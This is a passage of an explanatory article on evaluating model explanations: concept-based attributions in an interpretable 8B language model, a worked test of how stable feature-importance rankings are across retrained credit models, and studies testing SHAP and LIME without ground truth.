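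$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts don't account for. The concepts are part of the calculation, so no separate method has to estimate their contributions. The model is also trained to fill in random words hidden behind a special marker, so the marker can serve as a baseline already seen in training for measuring how much a word mattered.

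Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison doesn't show how much interpretability itself reduces performance, because the other models also had more training. In experiments with smaller models, the researchers compared versions trained with and without concepts and found that concepts had a small effect on how performance improved with computing power. They conclude that the loss in performance doesn't grow with scale, but this is an extrapolation for a model as large as Steerling-8B.

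The explanations are also less complete than the formula suggests. Concepts accounted for about 88% of the size of the output scores, but some of those concepts are unnamed, so the share a person can read is lower. A language model rated how well the named concepts matched the words they favoured, giving an average of 3.8 out of 5. The paper also warns that a concept labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender, which would make the label misleading even if the concept's numerical contribution were correct.

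Models trained this way all use the same list of named concepts, which makes their explanations easier to compare than those of separately trained sparse autoencoders. But a retrained model may weight those concepts differently, so its explanation of a given sentence can still change.

### A practical test of consistency

A bank can measure how consistent its explanations are before it relies on them:

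1. Choose the explanation method, the baseline and the rule for absent features, and record them before looking at any results.
2. Retrain the model several times on the same data with different seeds, and keep the versions that are about as accurate as the best.
3. Explain the same cases for every version, using the same background data and random samples.
4. Explain one version several times with new samples, to see how much of the variation comes from the explanation method.
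5. Report how often each pair of features changes order, and which pairs are tied.

If the seed has no effect on training, as with XGBoost at its default settings, the bank can vary the training cases instead. The results then include the effect of changing the data.

Suppose the bank keeps ten versions of its model and compares neighbouring features in the averaged ranking. For each pair, it estimates the share of models that reverse the order from the gap between their average importance scores and the standard deviation of that gap.

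| Pair | Average gap | Standard deviation | Z | Models that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments above debt | 0.20 | 0.08 | 7.9 | 0.6% |
| Debt above income | 0.08 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 21% |
| Income above age of account | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 38% |

The order of the first pair is stable, and the bank should report the last pair as tied. The middle pair passes the Z-test, but about one in five retrained models would reverse its order. The bank should therefore report both the Z-test result and the reversal rate, because a reader who saw only the Z-test would think the order was settled.

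Retraining a few models can't rule out instability. If 10% of models reverse the ranking of a pair of features, five models will still all agree 59% of the time. Rejecting a flip rate of 10% or more at the usual 5% significance level takes 29 models that all agree. For boosted trees, *The Attribution Impossibility* offers a quicker check that compares how often a single model's trees use each feature. On the tumour data, 94% of the pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of the unstable pairs.

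### Testing explanations without knowing the right answer

Consistent explanations can still be wrong, and for real data nobody has correct explanations to compare them with. Researchers can instead check whether an explanation fits the model's behaviour.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested five such relationships on house-price and wine-quality data. They trained 85 models for each dataset and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine, all tree-based. The table shows how often SHAP and LIME failed each check.

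| Expected relationship | SHAP, houses | LIME, houses | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top feature affects the prediction more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own than the other model does | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
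| Changing an unimportant feature has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The third row suggests that when two models' explanations differed, the difference usually didn't match how the models responded to changes. But the check applied to at most 12% of model pairs. On the wine data, LIME named the same top feature for all 27 models in almost every case, while SHAP sometimes named different ones. Spieker and colleagues warn that such agreement may come from LIME rather than the models.

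A failed check doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, because SHAP doesn't measure the effect of a small change. In the bank's linear credit formula, an applicant with an average income gets a SHAP value of zero for income, which is correct when the baseline is the average income. But raising the applicant's income by $10,000 would raise the score by 20 points, so this correct explanation would fail the fourth check.

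Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object to tests based on altered inputs, because the altered inputs may be unlike any real case, and to using a linear model's weights as the correct answer. For a model with two features, every explanation that gives both features positive scores and ranks the first one higher gets full marks on the common agreement measures, whether the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.99 and 0.01.

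The AXE test takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how well they predict the model's output across real cases. It can detect a form of deception in which a model discriminates against real applicants but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP use. An explanation that hides the decisive feature scores badly because the features it ranks highest don't predict the model's decisions.

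However, a feature can predict a model's output even if the model doesn't use it. The bank's two income columns are identical, so an explanation that cites payroll records would score as well as one that cites tax records, even if the model uses only the tax records.
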